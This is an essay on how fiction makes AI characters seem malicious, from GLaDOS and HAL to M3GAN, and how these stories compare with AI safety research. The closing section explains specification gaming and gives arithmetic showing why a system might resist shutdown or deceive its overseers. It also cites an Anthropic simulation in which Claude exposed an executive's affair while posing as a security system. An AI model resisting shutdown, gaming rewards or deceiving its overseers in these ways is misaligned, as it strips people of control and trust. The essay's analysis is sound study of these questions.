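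The fight is hard enough that many players have to repeat it. In *Still Alive*, a review of the game, Short (2008) wrote that by about the tenth attempt she really wanted GLaDOS dead. She also noticed that repetition gave the self-justifying speeches a weight that the rest of the dialogue lacked. But GLaDOS didn't fully convince her as a character. Short thought GLaDOS ended up where one could have predicted from the beginning, and would have liked a few more facts about the past.

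GLaDOS explodes, and Chell lands outside among the wreckage. In 2010 Valve added a few seconds in which something drags Chell back inside. The last scene shows a cake with a lit candle, so the cake was real, though GLaDOS never meant Chell to have any. Over the credits, GLaDOS sings that she is still alive and that the experiment went well.

### How Valve arrived at her

GLaDOS came about in good part because the team behind *Portal* was small. No more than ten people worked on the game, and for the first year it had no story. Testers enjoyed the puzzles but asked what the puzzles were leading to. Human characters would have needed more animation than the team could manage. Wolpaw had noticed on an earlier game that colleagues laughed harder at his lines when a text-to-speech program read them out, so he wrote announcements for a similar voice to deliver in the opening room. The team found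 the voice "funny and sinister". Testers grew attached to it and worked harder at the puzzles, so the writers put it in every chamber.

Wolpaw explains in the commentary that the final voice began with a program reading each line aloud. The actress Ellen McLain imitated the recording, and the sound team flattened the pitch of her performance to make it more artificial. McLain, an opera singer, remembers that at first she copied the computer with no emotion. Valve then asked for more and more feeling, and GLaDOS "developed into a very sweet, passive-aggressive person".

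The writers made it a rule that GLaDOS shouldn't talk like a comic robot. She would sound like a machine but argue like a person. They also threw out earlier versions of the last battle, including one with so many rockets that testers stopped listening to her. The gas replaced a more complicated fight and meant the writers needed only six minutes of dialogue.

### Wheatley takes her place

*Portal 2* takes place long after the first game, when the laboratory has fallen into ruin. Wheatley, a chatty robot sphere, offers to help Chell escape but accidentally switches GLaDOS back on. GLaDOS explains that a recorder preserved the last two minutes of her life and forced her to relive them repeatedly. She says that someone else might want revenge, but that she is a bigger person than that, and that she and Chell have sixty years of testing ahead.

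GLaDOS no longer has to hide that Chell is a prisoner, so she relies mainly on guilt and insults. In the script lines collected in Valve Developer Community's *User:BEARD!/temp*, she reads out a test result that Chell is a horrible person, then adds that the test wasn't even measuring that. She mentions finding two people with Chell's surname in cold storage, promises a surprise reunion, and later admits that she made it up. Grewell argues in *Brain Damage* that such jokes are really aimed at the player, since the first-person view and direct address put the player in Chell's place. This is plausible for the remarks about Chell's test performance, because the player took the test. The jokes about her parents depend more on the player caring about Chell.

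Wheatley and Chell overthrow GLaDOS using the laboratory's own procedure for replacing its central core. GLaDOS refuses to give up her place, and an automatic announcer declares a stalemate. In *Portal voice lines sorted by character*, an unofficial collection by Martmists-GH, the announcer says a "stalemate associate" can resolve it by pressing a button. The player has to press it, which puts Wheatley, the second villain, in charge.

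Wheatley changes his mind about escaping almost as soon as he takes over GLaDOS's body. He moves her into a computer powered by a potato. She tells him that he is one of the cores the engineers attached to restrain her, and that his role was to feed her a constant stream of bad ideas. He loses his temper and knocks her and Chell down a shaft into the oldest part of the laboratory.

There they hear recordings of Cave Johnson, the founder of Aperture, made over about thirty years. His test subjects are first astronauts and war heroes, then homeless people paid sixty dollars each, and finally his own staff, for whom testing is compulsory. He mentions a man who broke every bone in his legs, and calls it "Tragic. But informative." GLaDOS's cheerful disregard for her subjects continues a company tradition. Elsewhere in the game, the announcer says that the laboratory's lethal androids have learned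 to read and received a single copy of the Laws of Robotics, "To share", Valve's joke about Asimov.

GLaDOS recognises the voice of Johnson's assistant, Caroline, as her own. Johnson, who is dying, has ordered his engineers to find a way to store a mind in a computer. If he dies before it is ready, he wants Caroline to run the company. He expects her to refuse out of modesty, and tells the engineers to make her do it. Then he adds, "Hell, put her in my computer." Strictly speaking, he tells them to force her to take the job, and the computer is an afterthought. Portal Wiki's *Caroline voice lines* lists unused recordings in which she tells Johnson "I don't want this!", but players don't hear them in the finished game. The link between Caroline and GLaDOS began as a way to save money, because the writers needed someone for Johnson to talk to and already had McLain.

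Wheatley now occupies GLaDOS's old body, which gives him a burst of euphoria each time a subject completes a test. He makes Chell run test after test and grows desperate as the effect weakens, while the laboratory he has neglected gets closer to exploding. When he finds two robots that can do the tests instead, he tries to kill Chell.

Chell beats Wheatley by opening a portal onto the Moon, which sucks both of them into space. GLaDOS, restored to her body, pulls Chell back and leaves Wheatley outside. She says she felt relieved when Chell was safe and traces the feeling to Caroline, whom she then deletes. In her next speech, reproduced on Antagonists Wiki, she says the best solution is usually the easiest one, that "killing you is hard", and that Chell should go and not come back. A door opens onto a field, and GLaDOS throws the scorched Companion Cube out after her.

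### Obedience, motherhood and surveillance

Burden and Gouglas compare the first game to the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. In the version Milgram published in 1963, a scientist told volunteers to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks, which the volunteers didn't know were fake. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the highest level. In their comparison, GLaDOS is the scientist, and the player is both the person giving the shocks and the person receiving them. The player suffers with Chell but also repeatedly sends her into danger, knowing that a new Chell will appear if she dies, much as a new cube drops from its chute when one is destroyed.

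GLaDOS's prompts in chamber 17 sound a lot like those of Milgram's scientist, who told hesitant volunteers that the experiment required them to continue. But those volunteers could refuse, and 14 of them did. A *Portal* player who won't burn the cube has to stop playing, so burning it is little evidence of obedience. The fire pit is a better test because the player can disobey and continue the game. Most of the testers disobeyed, though players also expect a game to let them survive.

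Burden and Gouglas are less convincing about the writing on the walls. In one hiding place, Rattmann has written that he isn't hallucinating, followed by "You are." He then writes that the companion cube would never desert him. Burden and Gouglas join "You are" to the start of the next sentence to get "You are. The companion cube", and take this as a warning to Chell about the player. In his commentary, Wolpaw says only that the hiding place hints at other people trapped in the building.

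Burden and Gouglas also see GLaDOS as a prisoner, since cables bind her to the laboratory she controls. They explain why she can't stop testing with the halting problem, a result in computer science that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. They conclude that she has to run tests to find out. But it can still be possible to know that a particular program will finish, and running one that never finishes wouldn't show that it never will. GLaDOS also never mentions the problem. The games give more support to their remark, in a note, that she is addicted to testing.

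In a 2020 article in the journal *Games and Culture*, Stephanie Harkin reads GLaDOS as a monstrous mother. Much of *Portal 2* fits this reading. GLaDOS wants to keep Chell at home for life, criticises her weight and clothes, and taunts her about the birth parents who gave her up. Wolpaw has compared GLaDOS to Livia Soprano, the manipulative mother in *The Sopranos*, though Erik Johnson, one of the sequel's developers, thought of her as a jealous ex-girlfriend. Harkin's reading fits the early chambers of the first game less well, because there GLaDOS sounds like an institution reading out its regulations.

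GLaDOS's voice can also be understood as a form of surveillance. Cameras hang in the chambers, and observation rooms look down through frosted windows. Lovejoy says the rooms were meant to make players feel watched without knowing by whom. GLaDOS confirms the feeling by commenting when Chell gets stuck or breaks a camera, so her early promise not to monitor a chamber is a lie. Burden and Gouglas read the game as anticipating a society run by metrics and monitoring. But watching gives GLaDOS power only while she also controls the doors. Once Chell gets behind the walls, GLaDOS can do little to stop her, though she can still follow Chell's progress and talk to her. Surveillance helps explain how GLaDOS keeps Chell prisoner, but it explains less about her motive.

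### Malicious or compelled?

GLaDOS seems to enjoy hurting people. The prank about Chell's parents has no scientific purpose. She also doesn't need to burn a test subject who has finished testing, although the burning, which she calls "victory candescence", could be just another step in Aperture's procedure. If so, she may be as indifferent to Chell as Johnson was to the man with the broken legs.

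*Portal 2* gives GLaDOS several excuses. Johnson's engineers put Caroline into the machine, perhaps by force, then attached other minds to interfere with her thinking. The body they gave her also rewards testing. Wheatley turns cruel after he takes over that body, and GLaDOS becomes kinder after she leaves it. This looks almost like an experiment on whether the machine is to blame, but she also loses her power and learns about Caroline while she is in the potato, so the player can't tell which of these changed her. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve on Portal 2 spoiler interview part one*, an interviewer suggested that the position corrupts whoever holds it. The writer Jay Pinkerton agreed about Wheatley, adding that it happens faster to a moron, but he thought that GLaDOS had been able to handle it and that the game leaves it vague whether the machine ever controlled her. GLaDOS likewise says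 the fading pleasure of testing never mattered to her because she was in it for the science. She lies habitually, but she stops testing Chell while she is back in that body, which would be difficult if she were addicted.

GLaDOS stops trying to kill Chell because she decides it isn't worth the effort, which also counts against pure malice. Someone who wanted Chell to suffer for its own sake would have put up with some trouble. But GLaDOS has no practical reason to rescue Chell from space or return the cube. She rescues Chell before deleting Caroline but returns the cube afterward, so either some of Caroline survives or GLaDOS had a little kindness of her own.

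GLaDOS doesn't extend this kindness to anyone else. In the sequel's two-player story, set after Chell has left, she sends two robots to open a vault where thousands of people lie in suspended animation. Within a week she has tried to turn the people into killing machines, and all of them are dead.

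## What conventions make a fictional machine seem malicious?

GLaDOS owes a good deal to HAL. Lamerichs (2021) points out in *Robots, Androids, and Deities*, a study of AI characters in video games, that players know GLaDOS through a voice and cameras, as the crew know HAL. A voice and a camera can't show facial expressions or gestures, so writers and directors have to suggest bad intentions in other ways. Audiences know these tropes so well that a polite computer with a red light looks suspicious before it has done anything.

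### The voice and the eye

HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship *Discovery One*, sounds equally pleasant whether he is playing chess or killing people. He murders three hibernating astronauts by switching off their life support. When Dave Bowman, outside in a small pod, tells him to open the door, he replies, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." Audiences expect a killer to show anger or distress, and when HAL shows neither, they conclude that he feels nothing for the crew.

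In *AI might be watching you*, the Associated Press credits the actor Douglas Rain with HAL's "disquieting calm". The director, Stanley Kubrick, had first cast Martin Balsam but thought he sounded "a little bit too colloquially American" and preferred Rain's blander accent. Anthony Hopkins later drew on HAL when he played Hannibal Lecter, the murderous psychiatrist in *The Silence of the Lambs* (1991). Calm is better evidence about Lecter than about HAL, because a man could have raised his voice, while HAL may have only one tone. Even when Bowman disconnects him, HAL uses the same tone to say that he is afraid.

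HAL's eye is a camera lens with a red and yellow dot at its centre, and there is one in almost every part of the ship. It never blinks, and nobody can tell what it is looking at, so the crew have to assume it sees everything. In one scene, Bowman and his colleague Frank Poole shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL. When HAL doesn't obey their order to turn the pod, they decide he can't hear them. Kubrick then cuts to HAL's silent view of their mouths, and the audience realises that HAL is reading their lips and that the two men don't know.

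Colour can also signal malice. In *2010: The Year We Make Contact* (1984), the sequel to *2001*, HAL's harmless twin SAL has a blue eye instead of a red one. In the 2023 remake of *System Shock*, SHODAN changes from blue to green when she turns malicious. Filmmakers have used red camera lights so often that viewers recognise them as a sign of a dangerous machine, even though the light is no evidence of what the software is like.

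### The machine that runs the place

HAL controls the doors and the air, so he can kill Bowman just by leaving a door shut. This trope makes the audience notice how much the victims depend on the machine, and the conveniences they saw earlier begin to look like weapons. Bowman survives by using an emergency airlock that opens by hand, which HAL doesn't control. He blows the door off his pod and crosses to the airlock through space without a helmet.

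SHODAN runs a space station orbiting Saturn and watches the player through its security cameras, which the player has to find and smash. In the German television series *Cassandra* (2025), a family moves into a 1970s house with a built-in electronic housekeeper, who wakes up when they arrive and soon wants the mother out of the way. A house is easier to leave than a space station, so the writers need another reason for people to stay. In *Cassandra*, the family stays because the others like the housekeeper.

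### Waking up

In many stories the machine changes at a particular moment. It refers to itself as "I", refuses an order or sends a message that nobody asked for. The audience infers that it now has its own wishes, and that these will conflict with the wishes of the people around it. Skynet wakes at a specified date and time, but the clearest case is AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). During a third world war, the United States, the Soviet Union and China each build an Allied Mastercomputer to run their forces. The American one becomes conscious, absorbs the other two and keeps the initials as its name, in reference to "I think, therefore I am".

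The awakening is quieter in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), where an American supercomputer built to prevent nuclear war announces that there is another system like it. The message is true and useful to the Americans, who didn't know about the Soviet computer, but it is frightening because nobody had asked for it. A film column in The Blaze says the machine then contacts its Russian counterpart and decides that it knows what is best for humanity.

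A machine's awakening looks different when the audience is on its side. In the game *Detroit: Become Human* (2018), the player controls androids that do housework, police work and sex work until they stop obeying. One of them, Markus, can lead a peaceful protest or a violent revolt, depending on the player's choices. Lamerichs reads these androids as slaves and Markus's story as a reference to racial injustice in the United States. The player watches a machine refuse an order, as in the other stories, but sees the refusal as an escape.

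### The restraint comes off

In some stories, a machine turns malicious because someone removes its safeguards. In *System Shock* (1994), the player is a hacker who removes the ethical constraints from SHODAN, a space station's computer. She decides that she is a god, kills most of the crew and uses a virus to turn the survivors into her servants. The player spends the rest of the game trying to undo the damage.

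The trope suggests that the malice was there all along and that the constraints held it back. But the constraints could equally have been part of SHODAN's character, in which case the hacker changed her by removing them rather than exposing what she was. The designers originally wanted players to be able to restore the constraints instead of destroying her, but this was too difficult to build. The 2023 remake ends this way, and SHODAN becomes docile again. That ending fits either reading, since restoring the constraints would make her docile whether they held back her malice or were part of her character.

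### Someone reaches for the plug

A fictional machine under suspicion usually becomes violent when people try to disconnect it. HAL learns that Bowman and Poole may switch him off, and he soon kills Poole. Whatever first turned HAL against the crew, the audience now sees a creature defending itself. M3GAN, the robot doll in the 2022 film of that name, nearly hangs one of the engineers who try to shut her down. In *Colossus*, the leaders of both countries cut the link between the two computers, which respond by launching missiles.

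In these plots, switching off a suspect machine is a sensible precaution, but trying to do it puts people in danger. The trope also creates sympathy for the machine. Bowman climbs into HAL's core and pulls out his memory modules one at a time, saying very little, while HAL pleads with him. As HAL loses his mind, he sings "Daisy Bell", a song he learned when he was new, and he sounds like a victim even though he has killed people. In *2010*, HAL's designer tells him that the humans' escape will destroy him, and HAL thanks him for the truth and cooperates. The scene is tense only because audiences remember what HAL did in the first film.

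### The lie and the explanation

A machine can seem helpful for hours until one discovery changes how the audience understands everything it has done. *System Shock 2* (1999) uses this convention. The player is a soldier on a starship overrun by monsters, and a scientist, Janice Polito, guides him by radio. When he reaches her office, he finds that she has been dead for a long time. An AI called SHODAN has been impersonating Polito, and the monsters are SHODAN's creations, which no longer obey her. The soldier still needs SHODAN's help, so he has to keep working with her, and she betrays him once the monsters are beaten.

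Ken Levine, the lead writer, found the twist hard to write and met resistance from his team. The box nearly gave the twist away because SHODAN's face was on the front. The developers had objected, but the publisher's other artwork wasn't good enough.

The player infers from the body in the office that SHODAN planned the whole deception. That inference is sound, because she chose a false name and kept using it. But the discovery doesn't show that she enjoys causing harm, since a spy would do the same for a cause.

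The explanatory speech comes when the machine no longer needs to hide. AM's is the most famous. AM enters the mind of the unconscious narrator, Ted, and shows him a pillar covered in writing. It declares that engraving the word "hate" on every part of its millions of miles of circuits wouldn't express a billionth of what it feels. Colossus promises to end war and famine, and predicts that people will come to love it. In *Doki Doki Literature Club!* (2017), a dating game that turns into horror, a character called Monika discovers that she is software, deletes her rivals and then talks to the player about herself for almost an hour, according to Lamerichs.

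Speeches like these reassure the audience in one respect, because people can understand a villain who has reasons. They also show that the machine cares what people think of it. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, never gives such a speech, which is one reason viewers still disagree about her.

### How the machine loses

Television heroes once often defeated computers with logic. In the *Star Trek* episode "I, Mudd" (1967), Captain Kirk tells an android that everything the swindler Harry Mudd says is a lie. Mudd then tells the android, "I am lying." It can't decide whether to believe him, and smoke comes out of its head. The scene suggests that machines, unlike people, can't live with contradictions. *Portal 2* makes fun of this idea when GLaDOS tries a paradox on Wheatley, who is too dim to notice it. *WarGames* is a more thoughtful version because its computer gives up on nuclear war without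 being tricked. It does so after playing noughts and crosses against itself and finding that good play always ends in a draw.

Disconnecting a machine, as in HAL's case, takes only courage and access, but a defeat that takes ingenuity gives the audience more to enjoy. To get rid of Monika, the player has to leave the game, find its folder on the real computer and delete her file, as she did to the other characters. In *M3GAN*, a girl named Cady fights the doll using Bruce, an older robot that people can rely on and that has no mind of its own, since it only copies its operator's movements.

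Lamerichs concludes that in these games the AI and the player can't both be free. This is true of Monika, but *Portal 2* ends with GLaDOS in charge of her laboratory and Chell free to go. In other stories the machine wins. Colossus is still in control when the film ends, and AM's captives escape it only by dying.

### Five motives

The same tropes can serve machines that want very different things.

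| Machine and work | What sets it off | Stated motive | How it deceives | Whom it harms | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | It becomes conscious while running a world war | Hatred of the humans who made it | Shows its captives false images and alters their minds | Nearly all of humanity, then five captives | Four captives die at each other's hands, and AM turns the fifth into a helpless blob |
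| SHODAN, *System Shock* (1994) and *System Shock 2* (1999) | A hacker removes her ethical constraints | She is a god, and humans are flawed | Poses as a dead scientist | The crew of a space station, and later a starship's crew through her creations | The player beats her twice, but she escapes into a woman's body |
| Ava, *Ex Machina* (2014) | Her maker keeps her locked up and plans to replace her | To get out and see people | Acts as if she is in love with a visitor | Her maker, whom she stabs, and the visitor, whom she locks in | She leaves by helicopter and disappears into a city |
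| M3GAN, *M3GAN* (2022) | Her task of protecting a child, pursued with growing independence | To keep the child safe | Hides her video records and stages two murders as a murder-suicide | A dog, a neighbour, a bully and two employees of her maker's company | The child stabs her processor, but a camera in the house then turns by itself |
| The Entity, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) | A cyberweapon becomes self-aware | It says little, but demands shelter from the nuclear war it is preparing | Fakes sonar signals, voices and video | A submarine's crew, and potentially everyone | A thief on the hero's team traps it in a storage device |

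AM is the only one of the five machines whose main purpose is to make people suffer. It has killed almost everyone and keeps five people alive for 109 years to torture them. Ted, one of the captives, thinks AM does this because it can think but can't create anything or go anywhere, and it blames humanity for that. Ellison compared AM to a neglected child in an unloving family. When Ted realises that AM can't stop the captives from killing each other, he and Ellen kill the other three, and then he kills her. AM then turns Ted into a creature that can't kill itself and, as in the story's title, has no mouth.

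SHODAN hurts people because she considers them beneath her. She taunts the player, and the designers wanted players to hate her for what she did to them rather than because they were told to. But she mainly wants to remake the world, using people as material. In the second game she begins to rewrite reality. Lamerichs notes that in older stories, such as *Frankenstein*, the human inventor was accused of playing God, whereas in several recent games the machine plays God.

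Ava is harder to judge. Nathan, who runs a technology company, has built her and invites a young programmer called Caleb to decide whether she has a mind. She causes power cuts that switch off the cameras, and during them she warns Caleb not to trust Nathan. Nathan later reveals that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to escape, which she does. *The Blaze*'s column says that she uses both men for selfish purposes, then questions whether a robot can be selfish. A prisoner who tricks a jailer isn't necessarily malicious. Ava also leaves Caleb locked in, which is worse because he has just helped her, but he is the only living person who knows what she is. The film doesn't settle whether she leaves him out of prudence, indifference or resentment.

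The doll in M3GAN starts with a motive that anyone would approve of. Cady has lost her parents in a car crash, and her aunt Gemma, a robot designer, assigns M3GAN to look after her. When the neighbour's dog bites Cady, M3GAN kills the dog and then the neighbour. This is excessive as protection, but every victim except the last two has threatened or upset Cady in some way. By the end, M3GAN has become possessive. She wants to be Cady's only parent and attacks the girl when she resists. The screenwriters also make M3GAN sarcastic enough that she seems to be enjoying herself.

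The Entity seems to want power mostly because other characters say it does. It seldom speaks for itself, and acts through a human agent and by imitating people the heroes trust. It first sinks a Russian submarine by making the crew believe they are under attack. In the second film it takes over the world's nuclear arsenals one country at a time and looks for a secure bunker in which to survive the war. This could be a plan for domination or only for survival. The desire for power is at least as clear in the governments, most of which want to capture the Entity rather than destroy it because whoever controlled it could decide what everyone else believed.

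### Why so many of them are women

Three of the five machines in the table have women's or girls' voices or bodies, as do GLaDOS and Monika. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common the pattern is, and many fictional machines are male or sexless, including HAL, Colossus and Skynet. The pattern dates back at least to Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), in which an inventor gives his robot the face of Maria, a woman the workers trust, and the robot incites them to riot.

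A machine's job partly explains its gender. Writers often make the machine a carer, housekeeper, secretary or lover, roles that stories have traditionally given to women. Technology companies did the same with their voice assistants. Lamerichs cites Liz Faber's book *The Computer's Voice*, which argues that Siri, Apple's assistant, descends from the computer voice in *Star Trek*. Lamerichs also reads GLaDOS as a feminine assistant modelled on a secretary. This reading fits the sequel, which introduces the secretary, better than the first game, which Valve wrote without her. Machines that run wars are more often male or sexless, which suggests that writers choose a machine's gender to suit its job.

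A second explanation concerns the men who build or buy these machines. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan designs Ava's face and body to attract Caleb, who eventually asks whether Nathan based the design on Caleb's pornography searches. In *Subservience* (2024), a man buys a robot, played by Megan Fox, that becomes hostile after gaining a mind of its own. Such films can be read as criticism of men who want an obedient woman, or as a new version of the old story in which an attractive woman is a trap, and often they are both. *Ex Machina* makes Nathan repulsive, but it also ends with Caleb left to die because he trusted Ava.

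Writers also make machines seem malicious by modeling them on mothers. Cassandra wants a family, M3GAN wants a child, and in the thriller *Renner* (2025) a lonely programmer accidentally gives the AI life coach he builds the personality of his manipulative mother. A mother has authority over the people she looks after, and they find it hard to refuse her, so she can be controlling without raising her voice. A calm female voice can therefore be threatening in a different way from HAL's.

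Some of these conventions arose by chance. *System Shock*'s writers tried to avoid calling SHODAN "he" or "she", and the first edition, on floppy disks, had no room for her voice. When the game moved to CD, the team hired Terri Brosius, a singer in a local rock band, and SHODAN became female. The programmer Marc LeBlanc recalled that they had considered a male SHODAN who used a woman's voice, so that the "nagging, evil computer lady" would be one more of his deceptions. HAL changed from female to male. He was called Socrates in the early drafts and became Athena, a computer with a female personality, in later ones. During rehearsals Kubrick had an actress, Stefanie Powers, read the lines.

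A female voice isn't enough to make a machine seem dangerous, as the amiable SAL shows. Brosius, who voiced SHODAN, spoke without emotion but with odd rises and falls, as if SHODAN had studied human speech and got it slightly wrong. The sound designer then added glitches, partly inspired by the way HAL's voice breaks down. Without the odd delivery and the glitches, many of SHODAN's lines would sound like a recorded announcement.

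### What comedy does to the threat

HAL's apology to Bowman is almost a joke. The same formal, regretful refusal would be funny from a hotel receptionist, and it is horrible in *2001* only because it leaves a man to die. Comedy and menace both depend on the contrast between the machine's polite manner and its actions, so a small change in tone can turn one into the other. In 1999, Apple recreated HAL for an advertisement with the slogan "It was a bug, Dave".

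*M3GAN* switches between the two. Before she kills her maker's boss, the doll dances down a corridor towards him. Allison Williams, who plays Gemma, and the studio's marketing team debated whether to save the dance as a surprise. It went into the trailer, and people copied it widely on social media. Much of the audience therefore already liked M3GAN before the film began, and they could be frightened of her and still look forward to her next scene.

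Comedy makes the enemy weaker in the animated film *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021). PAL, a phone assistant voiced by Olivia Colman, sends robots to round up humanity after her inventor replaces her with a newer product. The Associated Press describes how the family's pug helps win the war. The robots can't tell whether it is a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread, and the effort short-circuits them. The scene follows an older convention in which a character defeats a machine with a paradox, such as the liar paradox. PAL's plan is as drastic as Skynet's, but viewers expect the family in a family comedy to survive.

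### Films of 2025 and 2026

*The Final Reckoning* keeps most of these tropes and treats them seriously. *Soulm8te*, a spin-off of *M3GAN* released in August 2026, keeps nearly all of them. David, a widowed programmer, tests a companion robot called Sara and alters her code to give her stronger emotions. She lies to him about an injury, and the composer titled the music for that scene "Sara's First Lie", which implies that more lies follow. David switches her off and hides her in a cupboard. When a technician comes to reset her, she seduces and kills him. David's colleague uses a car to push her off a cliff, but a year later he meets another man with a robot that looks just like her.

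*Companion* (2025) starts from a similar product but makes the robot, Iris, the sympathetic character. She doesn't know that she is a robot. It is her boyfriend, Josh, who plans a rich man's murder to get his money, tampers with Iris's settings so that she can kill the man, and lies about it. When the man attacks her, she kills him. By the time Iris gets hold of the phone app Josh controls her with and raises her own intelligence, most viewers want her to get away.

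*M3GAN 2.0* (2025) has the most elaborate reversal of these conventions. AMELIA, a military robot built from stolen M3GAN technology, tells her commander that she is self-aware and escapes. M3GAN, who has survived as a backup copy, says she regrets her behaviour and offers to help stop AMELIA. But AMELIA was never self-aware. Christian, a campaigner against AI, has been controlling her remotely and faked her awakening to frighten governments into banning the technology. His plan relies on people recognising the trope and concluding that she is a threat.

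The film soon drops this idea. AMELIA reboots, becomes self-aware after all and sets out to exterminate humanity. M3GAN sacrifices herself to stop AMELIA, though M3GAN has made another backup of herself. At the end, Gemma asks Congress for laws that would let people work alongside AI rather than simply control it.

*M3GAN* earned $181.8 million, and the sequel earned $39.1 million. A column in *The Blaze* blamed the sequel for betraying the first film's themes. The drop in earnings can't show whether audiences objected to a reformed M3GAN or just missed the horror film. The producer Jason Blum admitted that the studio had also changed the genre, the season and M3GAN's appearance, and the sequel opened against the racing drama *F1*.

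## How do the stories differ from what AI safety researchers worry about?

AI safety researchers rarely worry that a machine will come to hate people. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, drew on almost a decade of research into predictions about superintelligent machines. It concluded that nearly every careful version of these predictions rejected the robot uprising and attributed the danger to indifference. The physicist Stephen Hawking illustrated the idea with someone who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill without having anything against ants. Eden also complained that critics kept attacking the plots of films such as *The Terminator* as if they were the research. He thought more highly of *2001* and *Ex Machina*, whose machines he found subtler and more rational.

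### Doing well at the wrong thing

Specification gaming means earning a score while defeating its purpose. A clear case came in 2016, when OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The researchers wanted it to race well, but they measured this by the game's points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles knocking them over. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

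A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good measure. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on *CoinRun*, in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They rewarded the program only for getting the coin, which always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the program still jumped over the obstacles expertly but often ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to head for the end of the level, and testing it on the original levels could not have revealed this because reaching the end also meant reaching the coin.

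In most rogue-AI stories the machine breaks its rules or develops new desires, but these two programs did what their training had shaped them to do. *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) gives the example of asking a machine to get you to the airport as quickly as possible. A human driver already knows not to steal a car or cut through a playground, but nobody could write down every such exception. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that catastrophe requires only a very capable machine and people with an "imperfect ability to specify human preferences completely and correctly".

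### Why resist being switched off?

Researchers worry less about a boat going round in circles, which is easy to stop, than about systems for which staying switched on is an instrumental goal, as it was for the hospital's electricity-saving system. Eden traces the idea to Stephen Omohundro, who suggested in 2008 that self-preservation may be a basic drive in AI systems, and to Nick Bostrom, who thought it could emerge without anyone programming it.

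Suppose, for example, that a system scores 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off first. The system can prevent this, but the effort lowers its score by 0.02.

- If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90.
- If it prevents the shutdown, it gets 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

Preventing shutdown scores 0.08 higher than allowing it, and would still score higher as long as prevention itself lowered the score by less than 0.10. The calculation has no term for fear, hatred, or even survival. Once the system has finished the task, it gains nothing by staying on.

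This calculation depends on several assumptions. The system has to compare future outcomes, take the switch into account and have some way to interfere with it. The *CoinRun* program met none of these conditions. The attempt to prevent shutdown also has to be likely to succeed. If the operators are certain to switch the system off after a failed attempt, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 92%. Finally, the system must value only the finished task. Suppose instead that the operators would use the switch only if finishing the task would do harm, and that the system values that outcome at −1. Preventing the shutdown is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) − 0.02 = 0.78, less than the 0.90 expected from leaving the switch alone.

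So a system that shares its operators' aims and trusts their judgement has a reason to let them stop it. A system that has learned a slightly different aim may not count the harm, in which case the answer is still 0.98. Nobody writes such numbers into a large language model, so the arithmetic can't be used to predict what any particular model will do. It shows only that a machine could resist shutdown for ordinary, practical reasons.

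The 92% threshold also gives the system a reason to hide what it is doing. Researchers call this strategic deception, which means misleading someone to serve a goal rather than by mistake. For example, a system that expects its developers to retrain it for misbehaving could behave well whenever it thinks they are watching. VentureBeat describes a simpler case from a simulation run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed an executive's wife about his affair, posing as an automated security system and falsely claiming that company policy required the notice.

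### Six points of comparison

| Point | Typical rogue-AI story | Technical account |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Hatred, pride, revenge or fear | Whatever goal the system learned, with harm as a side effect or a means |
| Consciousness | The machine wakes up and then rebels | Not needed, because the danger depends on what the system can do |
| Deception | A secret plan, which the machine eventually explains | A way to score well or avoid correction, which may never come to light |
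| Resistance to shutdown | Fear of death | Useful for finishing almost any task |
| A single villain | One machine with a name and a voice | Possibly many copies or several systems, along with the people who set them up |
| Whether people win | They usually find a weakness in time | Nothing guarantees a weakness, so precautions matter more than heroics |

Consciousness is probably the biggest difference. Skynet goes to war because it becomes conscious. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, told Vesti.bg that he doesn't expect AI to cross a sudden threshold as it does in films. He thinks machine intelligence will keep developing unevenly, very strong at some things and childlike at others. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose writers are sceptical of predictions of doom, says software can do terrible damage without being self-aware.

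The ending differs because a film needs enough conflict to fill two hours. Bostrom has described a "good story bias" towards scenarios that make a good plot, and a long war that humans narrowly win is one of these. Some researchers think a real AI takeover attempt would succeed or fail quickly, which would give a film little material.

### The stories that come closest

HAL's trouble begins with two conflicting orders. He is supposed to give the crew accurate information, but the mission's planners have also told him to hide the real purpose of the voyage. The finished film only hints at this conflict, in a recorded briefing that plays after Bowman disconnects him. But in an early screenplay by Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke, as Rojas notes, Mission Control concludes that HAL's "truth programming and the instructions to lie" had created an "incompatible conflict".

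Killing the astronauts would free HAL from having to lie to them and stop them from disconnecting him. He tells Bowman, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." This is the argument that a system has a reason to resist shutdown because it can't complete its task once it is switched off. HAL also says he is afraid, but the argument doesn't depend on fear, and the plot would still make sense without it. The plot of *Terminator*, by contrast, depends on Skynet's hostility to humanity.

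In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American government wants a defence computer that no enemy can disable, so its designer, Charles Forbin, seals it inside a mountain where nobody can reach it. This means his own side can't switch it off either. Colossus controls the missiles and has an order to prevent war, which it does by threatening both sides. When engineers try to disable the warheads under cover of routine maintenance, Colossus sets off two of them in their silos. "The object in constructing me was to prevent war," it tells the world. "This object is attained." Its makers got what they asked for but lost control of the computer. Colossus sounds like an ordinary film villain only when it predicts that people will come to love it.

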